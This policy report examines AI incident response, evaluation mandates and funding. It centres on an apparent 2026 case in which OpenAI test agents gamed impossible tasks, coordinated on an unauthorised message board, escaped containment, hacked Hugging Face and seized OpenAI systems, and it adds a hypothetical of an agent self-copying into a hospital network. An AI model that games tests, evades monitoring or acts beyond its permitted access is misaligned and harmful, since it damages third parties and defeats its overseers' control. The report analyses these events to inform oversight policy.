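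METR does not charge developers for these assessments, which avoids some conflicts of interest but leaves donors to pay the staff. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack* argues that competition pushes companies to spend on making models more capable instead of more reliable, and that philanthropy is too limited to make up for this neglect. The group is campaigning for federal research money and gives no totals for company or philanthropic spending. Its argument is most convincing for general research on testing methods, which benefits a company less than testing its own product does.

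Developers also don't bear all the harm when their own tests go wrong. Hugging Face had no part in the evaluation that caused the July attack, but its own staff had to find and stop it. A developer weighing the cost of a slower, better-contained test against the risk to itself would leave out most of the harm to others, unless it expected to pay for that harm later.

### The federal response to Claude Mythos

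Claude Mythos was much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks without human help. According to IFP, the White House hastily set up an interagency task force in the days after its release, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank heads into an impromptu meeting. CISA, the cybersecurity agency, still lacked access weeks later. IFP gave this account to argue for a bigger CAISI, so it had a reason to stress the disorder.

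The government itself had created an obstacle to CISA's access to Mythos, so the agency's lack of access does not show that Anthropic refused it. Around March 2026, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) reports that by early May the White House was looking for a way around a ban on agencies using Anthropic's products so that they could use Mythos. IFP does not explain why CISA was left without the model. If the ban was the reason, a law ordering Anthropic to open its models to the government would not have given CISA access.

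A shortage of money explains only a small part of this. A larger CAISI could have told other agencies sooner what Mythos could do, and might have anticipated the problem. But lifting a ban, choosing a lead agency and inviting bankers to a meeting cost very little.

The evidence is stronger that the government had neither assigned responsibility nor made a plan. The White House would hardly have needed a new task force if an existing body had been in charge, and IFP notes that officials had more than a year of warning that AI was approaching this level of skill. The two causes are hard to separate here because either would have led to the same improvisation. Both support placing a duty on the government, such as a standing rule about which agency leads and how the others get access to a new model.

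It is also unclear how much harm the improvisation did. The response was clearly unprepared, but there is less evidence that it was ineffective. IFP does not identify a bank or utility that suffered because CISA was late, and a meeting called at short notice can still be useful.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI tested how good its models were at hacking by giving tens of thousands of AI agents the task of breaking into test software, with some safeguards switched off and no intended access to the internet. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found a way onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face without any human telling them to, partly to learn how OpenAI would mark the test. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 had joined the attack.

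The agents obtained passwords and some internal data and copied four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also took over part of OpenAI's own systems.

A safety evaluation caused this incident, so more evaluation isn't always safer. A law that required more tests of dangerous abilities but had no rules on containing the models could increase the risk of another such attack.

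The following dates come from OpenAI's accounts, METR and Axios.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet |
| June 27 | A security tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the evaluation continue |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage; it later makes repairs and resumes its evaluations |
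| July 11 | Agents start running their own code on Hugging Face's servers |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces an attack by an AI agent of unknown origin |
| July 19 | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate |
| July 20–21 | OpenAI connects its agents to the attack, tells Hugging Face and informs the public |
| July 29 | METR's team starts work at OpenAI |
| August 26 | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

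### Who detected it

Hugging Face's security staff used their own AI tools to detect and stop the intruders. The company reported the attack to law enforcement before anyone knew who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Fortunately, the agents attacked a technology company with capable defenders, whereas a small hospital might have noticed the intrusion much later.

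OpenAI took nine days to make the connection after code first ran on Hugging Face's servers. It already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The company used this software on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. OpenAI later estimated that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

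That estimate benefits from hindsight, and OpenAI has an interest in showing that its tools work. Another alert might not have been enough, since staff had received one on June 27 and carried on.

OpenAI had the right tool and the staff to run it, so money was not its main obstacle. It also had an AI incident response plan at the time, but it had trouble assigning responsibility and putting the plan into practice. One team had seen the message board in May, but the managers handling the July 5 incident did not know about it or did not grasp its importance. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can stop an evaluation. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

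The hospital and oil spill plans described earlier had a similar weakness, since nobody had made sure they would work. An unannounced exercise at OpenAI in June might have revealed that on-call staff were reluctant to stop a test. Commercial pressure may have contributed to that reluctance, though OpenAI does not mention it.

### The terms of METR's investigation

OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its understanding of the attack. It also invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both non-profits, to study how the agents behaved.

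The researchers could read the agents' records only at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first offered them two days and then invited them back twice, for six days in all. It set the dates they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and agreed with them on seven questions. Those dates excluded the warning signs in May and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own systems on July 19. The researchers also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI had investigated or remedied the incident, and according to Mission Local, they could not assess whether its safeguards had been effective.

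OpenAI could remove any confidential information from METR's report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR wrote that, except where the report indicates otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR also admitted that worry about discouraging other developers from inviting investigators had affected some of its drafting and editing choices, though it stands by its findings. Even unpaid investigators have a reason to soften their criticism if they need developers to invite them to investigate future incidents.

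The extra visits greatly improved the investigation. OpenAI first supplied about 285 records, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. It later provided 1,196 records from agents that had used the message board, including some from the first set. METR thinks the final set contains well over 95 percent of the relevant messages. The METR researcher Ajeya Cotra said in The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* that the team understood some of the main points about how the agents had organised themselves only on the last day. The report would have been much worse if OpenAI had stopped after the two days it first offered, and nobody could have made the company continue.

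The team had so little time that it used AI to read most of the material. The model it used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two that had taken part in the attack, and METR's chief scientist found that it too readily accepted the claims of the agents it was studying. With more staff or a longer visit, the team could have checked more by hand.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thinks the investigation missed what may be the most important part, the takeover of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI covered the takeover in its own report, but no outside investigator has published an account of it on similar terms.

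### What public bodies did

The visible federal response was small. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, a White House official said that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had been briefed and was monitoring the situation (Reuters, *Trump tech adviser was briefed on OpenAI agent going rogue*, 2026). The FBI declined to comment (Combs, *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, 2026). The FBI may have investigated privately, since Hugging Face had gone to law enforcement.

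Nobody in the federal government was clearly responsible for investigating. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that Congress had passed no law defining an AI incident or assigning someone to investigate one. The White House had shown developers the final version of its new testing framework in early August, after the attack, but it still had no process for reporting incidents to the public. Officials did not let the companies copy or photograph the document, so the companies were relying partly on memory to follow it.

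States were more active, but they mostly issued demands. Iowa's attorney general led a group of 15 states that told OpenAI to stop this kind of test until it could show the tests were under control (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). Alabama sent a subpoena in late August. In September, Missouri senator Josh Hawley opened his own inquiry, described in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026). Around that time, Mission Local reported that members of Congress had had little success obtaining records.

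California had a law on reporting AI incidents, but a state emergency official told a hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The lawyers Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that most of the law's categories require injury, death or enormous damage. OpenAI has since asked California to toughen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

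For the investigation, there is strong evidence of two causes: outsiders had no right of access, and no federal body had responsibility. The lack of a public reporting process also suggests that there was no adequate federal plan. There is much less evidence that money was the problem. More funds would have helped CAISI analyse the records, but it would first have needed OpenAI's permission to see them.

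### What legal powers could have added

A public investigator with legal powers could have interviewed the staff who let the evaluation continue on June 27. It could have obtained the records from May and July 19, run the models itself, and published its findings without giving OpenAI a right to edit them. It could also have ordered the company to keep similar tests on hold, which the 15 states could only demand in a letter. OpenAI paused some training and held back its largest planned run, but it decided when to restart.

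Such an investigator is less likely to have prevented the attack. Nobody outside OpenAI knew about the message board in June, so an agency would have needed an earlier report. Even a duty to report every containment failure might not have produced one, because the managers in charge had not recognised what was happening. A requirement to run the monitoring software on every dangerous evaluation would have addressed the problem more directly, if somebody had checked that OpenAI complied.

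Voluntary access also produced results faster than legal compulsion. METR's team entered OpenAI's offices eight days after the company admitted its part and published about five weeks after the admission. California has subpoena power, but in November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was still complaining that OpenAI had not answered detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A company facing a lawsuit has reason to let its lawyers check every answer. An investigator with legal powers could ask for cooperation first, then use those powers to obtain whatever the company refuses to show.

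Voluntary disclosure answered many of the questions Arnold and Llerena had asked in July, including how OpenAI found the attack and whether there had been earlier signs. But it was incomplete. Mission Local describes a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, an incident the company had not previously disclosed.

### The White House pact

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a one-page voluntary agreement on AI safety. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House meeting, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), but neither appears among the signatories.

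NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) lists four commitments. Each company would monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, hire an independent outside auditor, and set up a board committee to make sure problems get fixed. The agreement has no penalties and does not specify what standards the auditors should apply or who chooses them, so a developer could choose the auditor it pays, which would create a conflict of interest.

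President Trump called the pact "morally binding" and said he would name someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about ten people (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). ABC News reported that, as of November 8, the administration had not explained how it would monitor the companies.

Three of the pact's four commitments would have added little on paper in July, because OpenAI already had a safety committee, a response plan and monitoring software. The fourth, an outside auditor, is the most useful. A competent auditor might have noticed that the monitoring software did not cover the company's most dangerous evaluations, although it would have needed permission to look at those evaluations.

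The signatories accepted that it may make sense to make these steps law over time. Until then, a company that ignored one would risk embarrassment if anyone found out, which could take a long time without monitoring or published audits.

### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued OpenAI, alleging that it had misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state relied on a general law against unfair business practices and on public nuisance law, which covers conduct that endangers a community. It is asking a court to order changes at the company and take away any profits from the alleged misconduct. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI replied that California was singling it out over a problem every major AI developer has found, and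 that it had been open about the incident and strengthened its safeguards. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The case supports the view that developers can face legal consequences without a special AI law, but its deterrent effect is hard to predict. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and the complaint mentions more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named companies, the penalty would be $400,000, the same as the value of METR's computing credits. If it counted every misled customer, the total could be far larger. Giving up profits or accepting court supervision could matter far more than the fines.

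The lawsuit may also discourage candour. OpenAI itself gave the attorney general's office the figure of more than 80 incidents. Arnold and Llerena had warned in July that companies that volunteer information face more scrutiny than those that keep quiet. Other developers could reasonably conclude that they should look less hard for such incidents or record less about them. Requiring every large developer to report incidents would reduce this disadvantage, especially if prompt reporting gave some protection from penalties.

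California argues in its suit that OpenAI's statements about safety were deceptive, so a specific public commitment can acquire some legal force even though it is voluntary. Companies may respond by keeping their promises or by making vaguer ones.

### How far these cases can be generalised

The Hugging Face attack shows that private incentives do not always ensure adequate safety work. OpenAI had money, skilled staff, a plan and a valuable reputation to protect, yet it missed or dismissed several warnings. One failure does not show how often developers fail or whether a mandate would have led to a better result.

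The failures that become public are also an unrepresentative sample. This one became public because the victim noticed and announced it. METR's 44 incidents and OpenAI's more than 80 suggest that many others have attracted little attention, though the two lists use different definitions and may overlap. A failure rate cannot be calculated because nobody has published the number of evaluations that went smoothly. Successes are even easier to miss, because a developer that finds a fault and quietly repairs it does not make the news.

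Both events involved leading American companies that the government and press watch closely, and mostly concerned hacking. They offer little guidance on a small developer with three safety staff, or on an emergency involving a biological weapon.

The European Union may eventually provide a better comparison, because its AI law requires developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. If regulators publish even the number of reports, researchers could compare it with what the same companies have disclosed voluntarily.

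## Legal duties on AI developers to report incidents and accept evaluation

Three American states and the European Union have made some safety work compulsory for AI developers. The least demanding laws make developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Illinois will also require outside audits, and several bills in Congress would require developers to let the government test their models.

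### Plans and incident reports in California

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers "frontier" models, which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting later fine-tuning, according to AGORA's archived copy of the act, *California SB 53* (2025). Most of its duties fall on large developers, those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

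A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe and what it does to reduce the risk. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion of property. The developer must also publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally.

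Under the law, a large developer must follow its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The developer chooses what to commit to in that framework, because the law doesn't prescribe any test or define an acceptable result.

Developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law lists four kinds:

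- Somebody steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death or injury.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- A model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

Only the last kind of incident requires no actual harm, and it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Smaller developers must also report incidents, but this part of the law doesn't fine them for failing to do so, because the $1 million penalty applies only to large developers.

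These reports could help with the government's lack of information about what happens inside AI companies, but the narrow definition limits how much they help. According to the state's emergency official, the definition left out the attack on Hugging Face.

No public evidence yet shows how well developers have complied. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state's first anonymised summary is due in 2027. Even then, a low number of reports could mean that serious incidents are rare, that the definition excludes most of them, or that developers aren't reporting them.

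### New York and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law, partly by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing.

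The biggest difference is the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. According to Davis Polk, a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's bank and insurance regulator, will run the scheme. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The EU's AI Act covers more models, because it presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must test such a model for dangers, including by red-teaming, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. Developers can sign an accompanying code of practice to help show compliance. It sets reporting deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious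 harm.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines a year later. A fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million. The AI Office can also demand information and evaluate a model itself. As written, the rules cover both incident reporting and access for testing, which no American law now in force does.

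A separate part of the AI Act requires incident reports about high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This requirement was due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal did not change the start date for incident reports about general-purpose models.

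### A fictional incident under the state laws

Suppose a developer called Alder has $2 billion in revenue and sells a frontier model in California and New York. On Monday, March 1, 2027, an AI agent that Alder uses internally escapes its test environment. It copies itself onto servers rented from two cloud companies, then breaks into a hospital group's network to look for more computing power. The hospitals' scheduling system fails, and ambulances have to go elsewhere. One patient suffers lasting harm because treatment comes too late.

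The hospitals assume that criminals are responsible. On Friday, March 5, Alder's security team traces the intrusion to Alder's own agent and learns about the patient. The team therefore concludes that Alder has lost control of a model and that someone was injured as a result.

If the copies are still endangering patients, California's 24-hour rule requires Alder to tell an appropriate authority by Saturday. Alder could choose the FBI, and the state might then not hear about it that day. New York's ordinary report is due on Monday, March 8, and California's on March 20, 19 days after the scheduling system failed.

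Both states ask for the same four things, which IRMI lists for New York: the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Alder could comply by writing that on March 1 an internal model escaped from a test and disrupted a hospital's computers, injuring a patient. That would be useful, but emergency staff would need much more information.

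| What responders need | Where it would come from |
|---|---|
| To know that an AI agent is responsible | Alder's report, by March 8 in New York and March 20 in California |
| To know which servers hold the copies | Alder, if it chooses to include this |
| To have those servers switched off | The cloud companies' cooperation, or a court order under some other law |
| To learn how the agent escaped | Alder's own investigation |
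| To warn other hospitals | The state, if it decides to pass the information on |
| To get the hospitals working again | The hospitals and anyone they hire |

In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review the report and may send it to the federal government or other state agencies. The law doesn't give the office a team to investigate or the power to order a shutdown. Alder may update its report but doesn't have to. Only the state can enforce the RAISE Act, so the patient couldn't sue under it, though ordinary negligence law might still apply.

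Suppose instead that hospital staff redirect every patient in time, so nobody is hurt, but the attack costs the hospitals $40 million. Alder would probably not have to report this in California unless the agent had deceived Alder's monitoring in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Loss of control counts only when it causes death or injury, and $40 million is far below the $1 billion threshold. The copies would be running on the same servers as in the first case, so the state could miss its best chance to act before somebody is hurt.

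### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 broadly follows the California and New York laws, and most of it takes effect on January 1, 2027. From 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with the law's framework requirements. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the auditor must be competent, pass checks for conflicts of interest and produce a report for publication. The state attorney general enforces the law.

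MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that the delay gives evaluators about a year and a half to build the expertise for these audits. They will need that time because very few people audit AI developers professionally. METR's three researchers needed AI to review the records of one incident at one company.

An audit could let outsiders check whether a company does what it has promised, which they can't do when testing is voluntary. It is less useful when the promise is inadequate. An auditor could have reported the gap in OpenAI's monitoring before the Hugging Face attack if the company's framework had required its monitoring software to cover every dangerous evaluation. If the framework had required monitoring only where the company thought it appropriate, the auditor might have found nothing wrong.

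### Licensed assessors in the FRONTIER Act

In June 2026, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the 269-page draft would have required every developer with yearly revenue above $500 million to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI. The draft would also have restricted state regulation for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

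In July, Obernolte and Trahan followed it with the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which keeps the licensed auditors but moves the licensing to a new Commerce Department official, the Under Secretary for AI Security. It sorts developers into three tiers, and each higher tier adds duties to those of the tier below.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Main additional duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 72 hours |
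| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion spent on AI | Publish and follow a framework; hire an auditor every year |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion spent on AI | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether the framework is good enough |

The assessor is the most important addition. An Illinois auditor checks whether a company complied with the law's framework requirements, whereas this assessor would also judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. It would report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. OpenAI had the right to remove confidential material from METR's report before publication, but under this bill a developer could redact only the public version, and the government could read the full one.

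After each report, the developer would have 14 days to say what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The assessor would then have seven days to say whether that was enough. A developer that refused to hire an assessor, provide access or respond could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

The bill's assessment provisions do not require developers to follow the assessor's advice, so a developer could pay for a critical report, reply to it and change nothing. But it would have to publish a redacted copy of the report, and the department's regulations would have to cover when corrective action is mandatory. If the assessor found an imminent risk of catastrophe, it would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model's release, development or internal use.

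This power over internal use would be valuable, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test. But the secretary could use it only for an imminent catastrophic risk, with the same thresholds as in California (50 people or $1 billion). *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that the government could see many incidents but act only on the large ones.

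The bill defines incidents more broadly than California does, counting theft of a model's weights or loss of control even if nobody is hurt. The 72 hours to report would start when the developer knew enough to reasonably believe that an incident had occurred. In late May, more than six weeks before the break-in, one team at OpenAI noticed agents reaching the internet. If that was enough to establish loss of control, OpenAI would have owed the government a report by early June. The government could then have asked questions well before the attack on Hugging Face, if it had people who understood the report.

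Assessors would find the bill's standard difficult to apply. It treats precautions as acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would produce $30 billion in benefits and might cause a $1 trillion disaster. Two honest assessors could easily put the chance of disaster at 1 percent and 5 percent. The first would pass the model, because the expected loss is $10 billion, and the second would fail it, because the expected loss is $50 billion.

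The assessor might also be tempted to please the developer that hires and pays it. Under the bill, it could lose its licence if a model it had verified proved inadequately protected, but it would be immune from most lawsuits over a catastrophe. Developers would not have to hire an assessor until a year after the department first licensed one with room for a client. If no qualified organisation could show that it was independent of the AI industry, the duty would never begin.

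### Compulsory government testing

Audits still leave the government relying on private organisations. Three bills would instead give it a legal right to examine models before release.

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. The Energy Department would set up a testing programme within 90 days of the bill becoming law. Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to take part and, on request, hand over the model's code, training data and weights. Developers that released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

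The bill sets no pass mark, so a developer that handed over everything the department asked for could apparently release a model that did badly in the tests. The programme would mainly produce evidence for Congress, including a recommendation within 360 days for permanent federal oversight, and would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the Secure A.I. Development Act in 2026. According to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*, the bill would require developers to give the NSA a model's weights and details of how it runs at least 21 days before release. A developer that broke this rule would be fined at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available. If a court imposed only the minimum for a model earning $10 million a day, the developer would lose 1 percent of the model's revenue, which it might accept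 to beat a competitor to market.

Gottheimer and Lawler's American AI Security Act has the strictest post-testing requirements, because developers would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations to release a model. MeriTalk reports that developers would also have to resubmit a model after substantial modifications, and that the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules.

All three would secure access to models, but evaluators also need enough staff to use that access. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill includes no money for the Energy Department and sets no deadline for finishing a test, so an understaffed department might collect the weights of every major model and examine only some of them.

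These bills would do less for incident response. The Energy Department would have to develop recommended containment methods and contingency plans, but the bill does not assign anyone to carry them out. Its ban also applies only when a model leaves the developer's custody, so it would not have prevented OpenAI's July test. If the programme had existed, government testers might have warned the company about what its agents could do.

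### Prospects in Congress

None of these bills was close to passing in 2026. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill was still in committee in June, nine months after its introduction, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*. The contents list published by Senator Marsha Blackburn's office shows an evaluation programme of the same name in her much broader draft. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* lists Obernolte and Trahan's bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, with sponsors from both parties.

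In September, Senate negotiators discussed letting the Commerce Secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable precautions and send in government auditors to test their products. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described the measure as unlikely to succeed, partly because President Trump had said that existing powers were adequate. That month, ARI (2026) and other campaign groups told Senate leaders that the government should set binding safety standards and require independent audits. In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released principles that included a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

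Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027 will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, which will be friendlier. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the incoming House and 56 in the Senate. If every member votes, overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so a law the president opposed would need considerable Republican support.

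People who want federal rules also disagree about whether those rules should override state laws. The Senate negotiators considered blocking states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks. A single federal rule would save developers from meeting several reporting deadlines for the same incident, but a weak one could remove existing protections. ARI wants a federal minimum that states can exceed. Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called overriding state laws a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

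### Fixed rules and changing models

Critics warn that tests written into law will soon be out of date, and that passing them would then divert a developer's best researchers from the dangers that matter.

None of the American laws or bills described here names a particular test. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises the FRONTIER Act for having licensed organisations judge each developer's framework instead of putting technical standards into the statute. These organisations would have to keep their methods current, and could lose their licences if technology made those methods obsolete. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) made a similar case for the earlier draft, arguing that private organisations are more agile than a federal regulator.

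This answers most of the objection, but the laws' computing threshold could still go out of date. If developers learn to train equally dangerous models with less computing, some of the most capable models will fall below 10^26 operations and escape the rules. California must review its definitions every year, but only the legislature can change them. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary raise the computing threshold but not lower it. Under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the Energy Department could propose a new definition, which would take effect only if a resolution approving it became law.

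Warner's bill avoids the problem by defining frontier models by what they can do. It covers models that perform well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public health (Sen. Warner's office, 2026). This definition would be less likely to become outdated, but a company might not know whether the law applied to its model until it had tested it.

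### Costs for smaller companies

A company with thousands of employees can afford lawyers and auditors much more easily than a start-up can. If regulation drives small developers out of the market, the largest companies will face less competition, and customers may have fewer careful developers to choose from.

California's revenue threshold exempts small companies from its most expensive duties, and the FRONTIER Act applies its audits only to developers that have spent at least $1 billion on AI. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill is much more vulnerable to this criticism because it sets no minimum revenue and covers anyone who substantially modifies, for commercial use, a model above the computing threshold. A ten-person company that adapted a large model with public weights might have to join the federal programme or risk a fine of $1 million a day.

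Exempting small developers also creates a risk when safety depends on the least careful developer. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may pose a catastrophic risk in the future, and that more legislation may then be needed. Free government testing would suit these companies better than an exemption or a duty to hire their own auditors.

Compulsory audits could also make government testing more expensive. Auditors would compete with CAISI for the few people who can evaluate advanced models, and CAISI already struggles to match industry pay. If a new audit firm hired ten CAISI researchers, developers would face more private scrutiny, but the government could test fewer models. The supply of skilled people should grow with demand, but probably not within the first year or two.

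### Doing the minimum

Companies may treat a legal minimum as a target, as local planners seem to have done with FEMA's hazard plans. California's law also gives developers a reason to promise less. A developer that promises 500 hours of outside red-teaming for each model breaks the law if it provides only 450. A cautious lawyer would recommend promising "appropriate" testing instead, because the developer might then provide only 50 hours without a clear violation.

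Illinois's audits could strengthen this incentive by making it more likely that somebody notices a broken promise. The FRONTIER Act addresses this better, because the under secretary would set minimum requirements for frameworks and the assessor of a very large developer could criticise one that was too vague. The government could also order an extra assessment at any time, for example after an incident.

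A rule that only required safety plans would change little for today's largest developers, which already publish them. It could still be useful if a new competitor wanted to skip this work or an established company considered abandoning it.

### Candour

Opponents of compulsory reporting worry that it, like California's lawsuit, will discourage companies from looking for or recording incidents. California's reporting deadline adds to this problem because the 15 days start only when a developer discovers an incident.

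The size of the fine affects whether a company reports an incident. Suppose a developer expects reporting to cost it $20 million in legal trouble and lost sales, and sees a 30 percent chance that the state will discover an unreported incident. California's maximum fine is $1 million for one violation, so the expected penalty for silence is only $300,000. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million for each day, so hiding the incident for 90 days could cost up to $90 million, or an expected $27 million, which would make reporting cheaper. The $20 million cost, the 30 percent chance and the 90 days are invented, and the example leaves out the damage to a company's reputation if a cover-up comes to light, but it suggests that California's fine alone gives a large developer little reason to report.

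Larger fines can make engineers even more reluctant to investigate, so it also helps to reduce the penalties for honest reporting. California keeps incident reports out of public records, but it doesn't promise leniency to companies that report promptly. In American aviation, pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. An AI law could offer similar protection for near misses while keeping full penalties for concealment and serious harm.

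Protecting employees who speak up also makes concealment riskier. California and Illinois require large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for safety concerns, with monthly updates for the person who raised them. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. OpenAI staff had already noticed the trouble in May, so a clear rule about who had to pass warnings on might have helped more there than whistleblower protection.

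## Who pays: fees, levies and spending duties on governments

The Hawley–Blumenthal bill would give the Energy Department the right to test AI models but no money to do it. A government can pay for such work out of taxes or get the money from developers, insurers or donors. Whoever pays may gain some influence over the results.

| Who pays | What it could raise | Stability | Main threat to independence |
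|---|---|---|---|
| Taxpayers, through appropriations | Whatever Congress votes ($10 million for CAISI in 2026) | Needs a new vote every year | Political pressure |
| The developer under test | Enough to test that developer's models | Lasts while the developer wants tests or the law requires them | The tester wants to be hired again |
| The whole industry, through a levy | $84 million from under 0.1 percent of two companies' revenue | Good if the law fixes the total | Industry bargains over the terms |
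| Insurers | Depends on how much AI risk they cover | Insurers can stop covering AI | Insurers ignore losses above the policy limit |
| Donors, through a foundation | Probably tens of millions of dollars | Often one-off | Donors choose the work |

### Taxpayers, developers, insurers and donors

Appropriations make testers independent of AI companies but not of politicians. CAISI could also receive less than its headline figure of $10 million. According to Federal Budget IQ, the statement accompanying the 2026 spending agreement called for "no less than" $55 million for NIST's AI research but only "up to" $10 million for CAISI.

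The administration could also move money within NIST. IFP estimates that about 70 percent of NIST's main research account of roughly $1.1 billion is flexible. Raising CAISI's funding from $10 million to the $84 million that IFP recommends would take about a tenth of that flexible money. It would come from other NIST laboratories, which may have little to spare. A House spending bill for 2027 would cut NIST by $160 million, to about $1 billion, according to Hill Heat's *Full Committee Markup of Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related* (2026).

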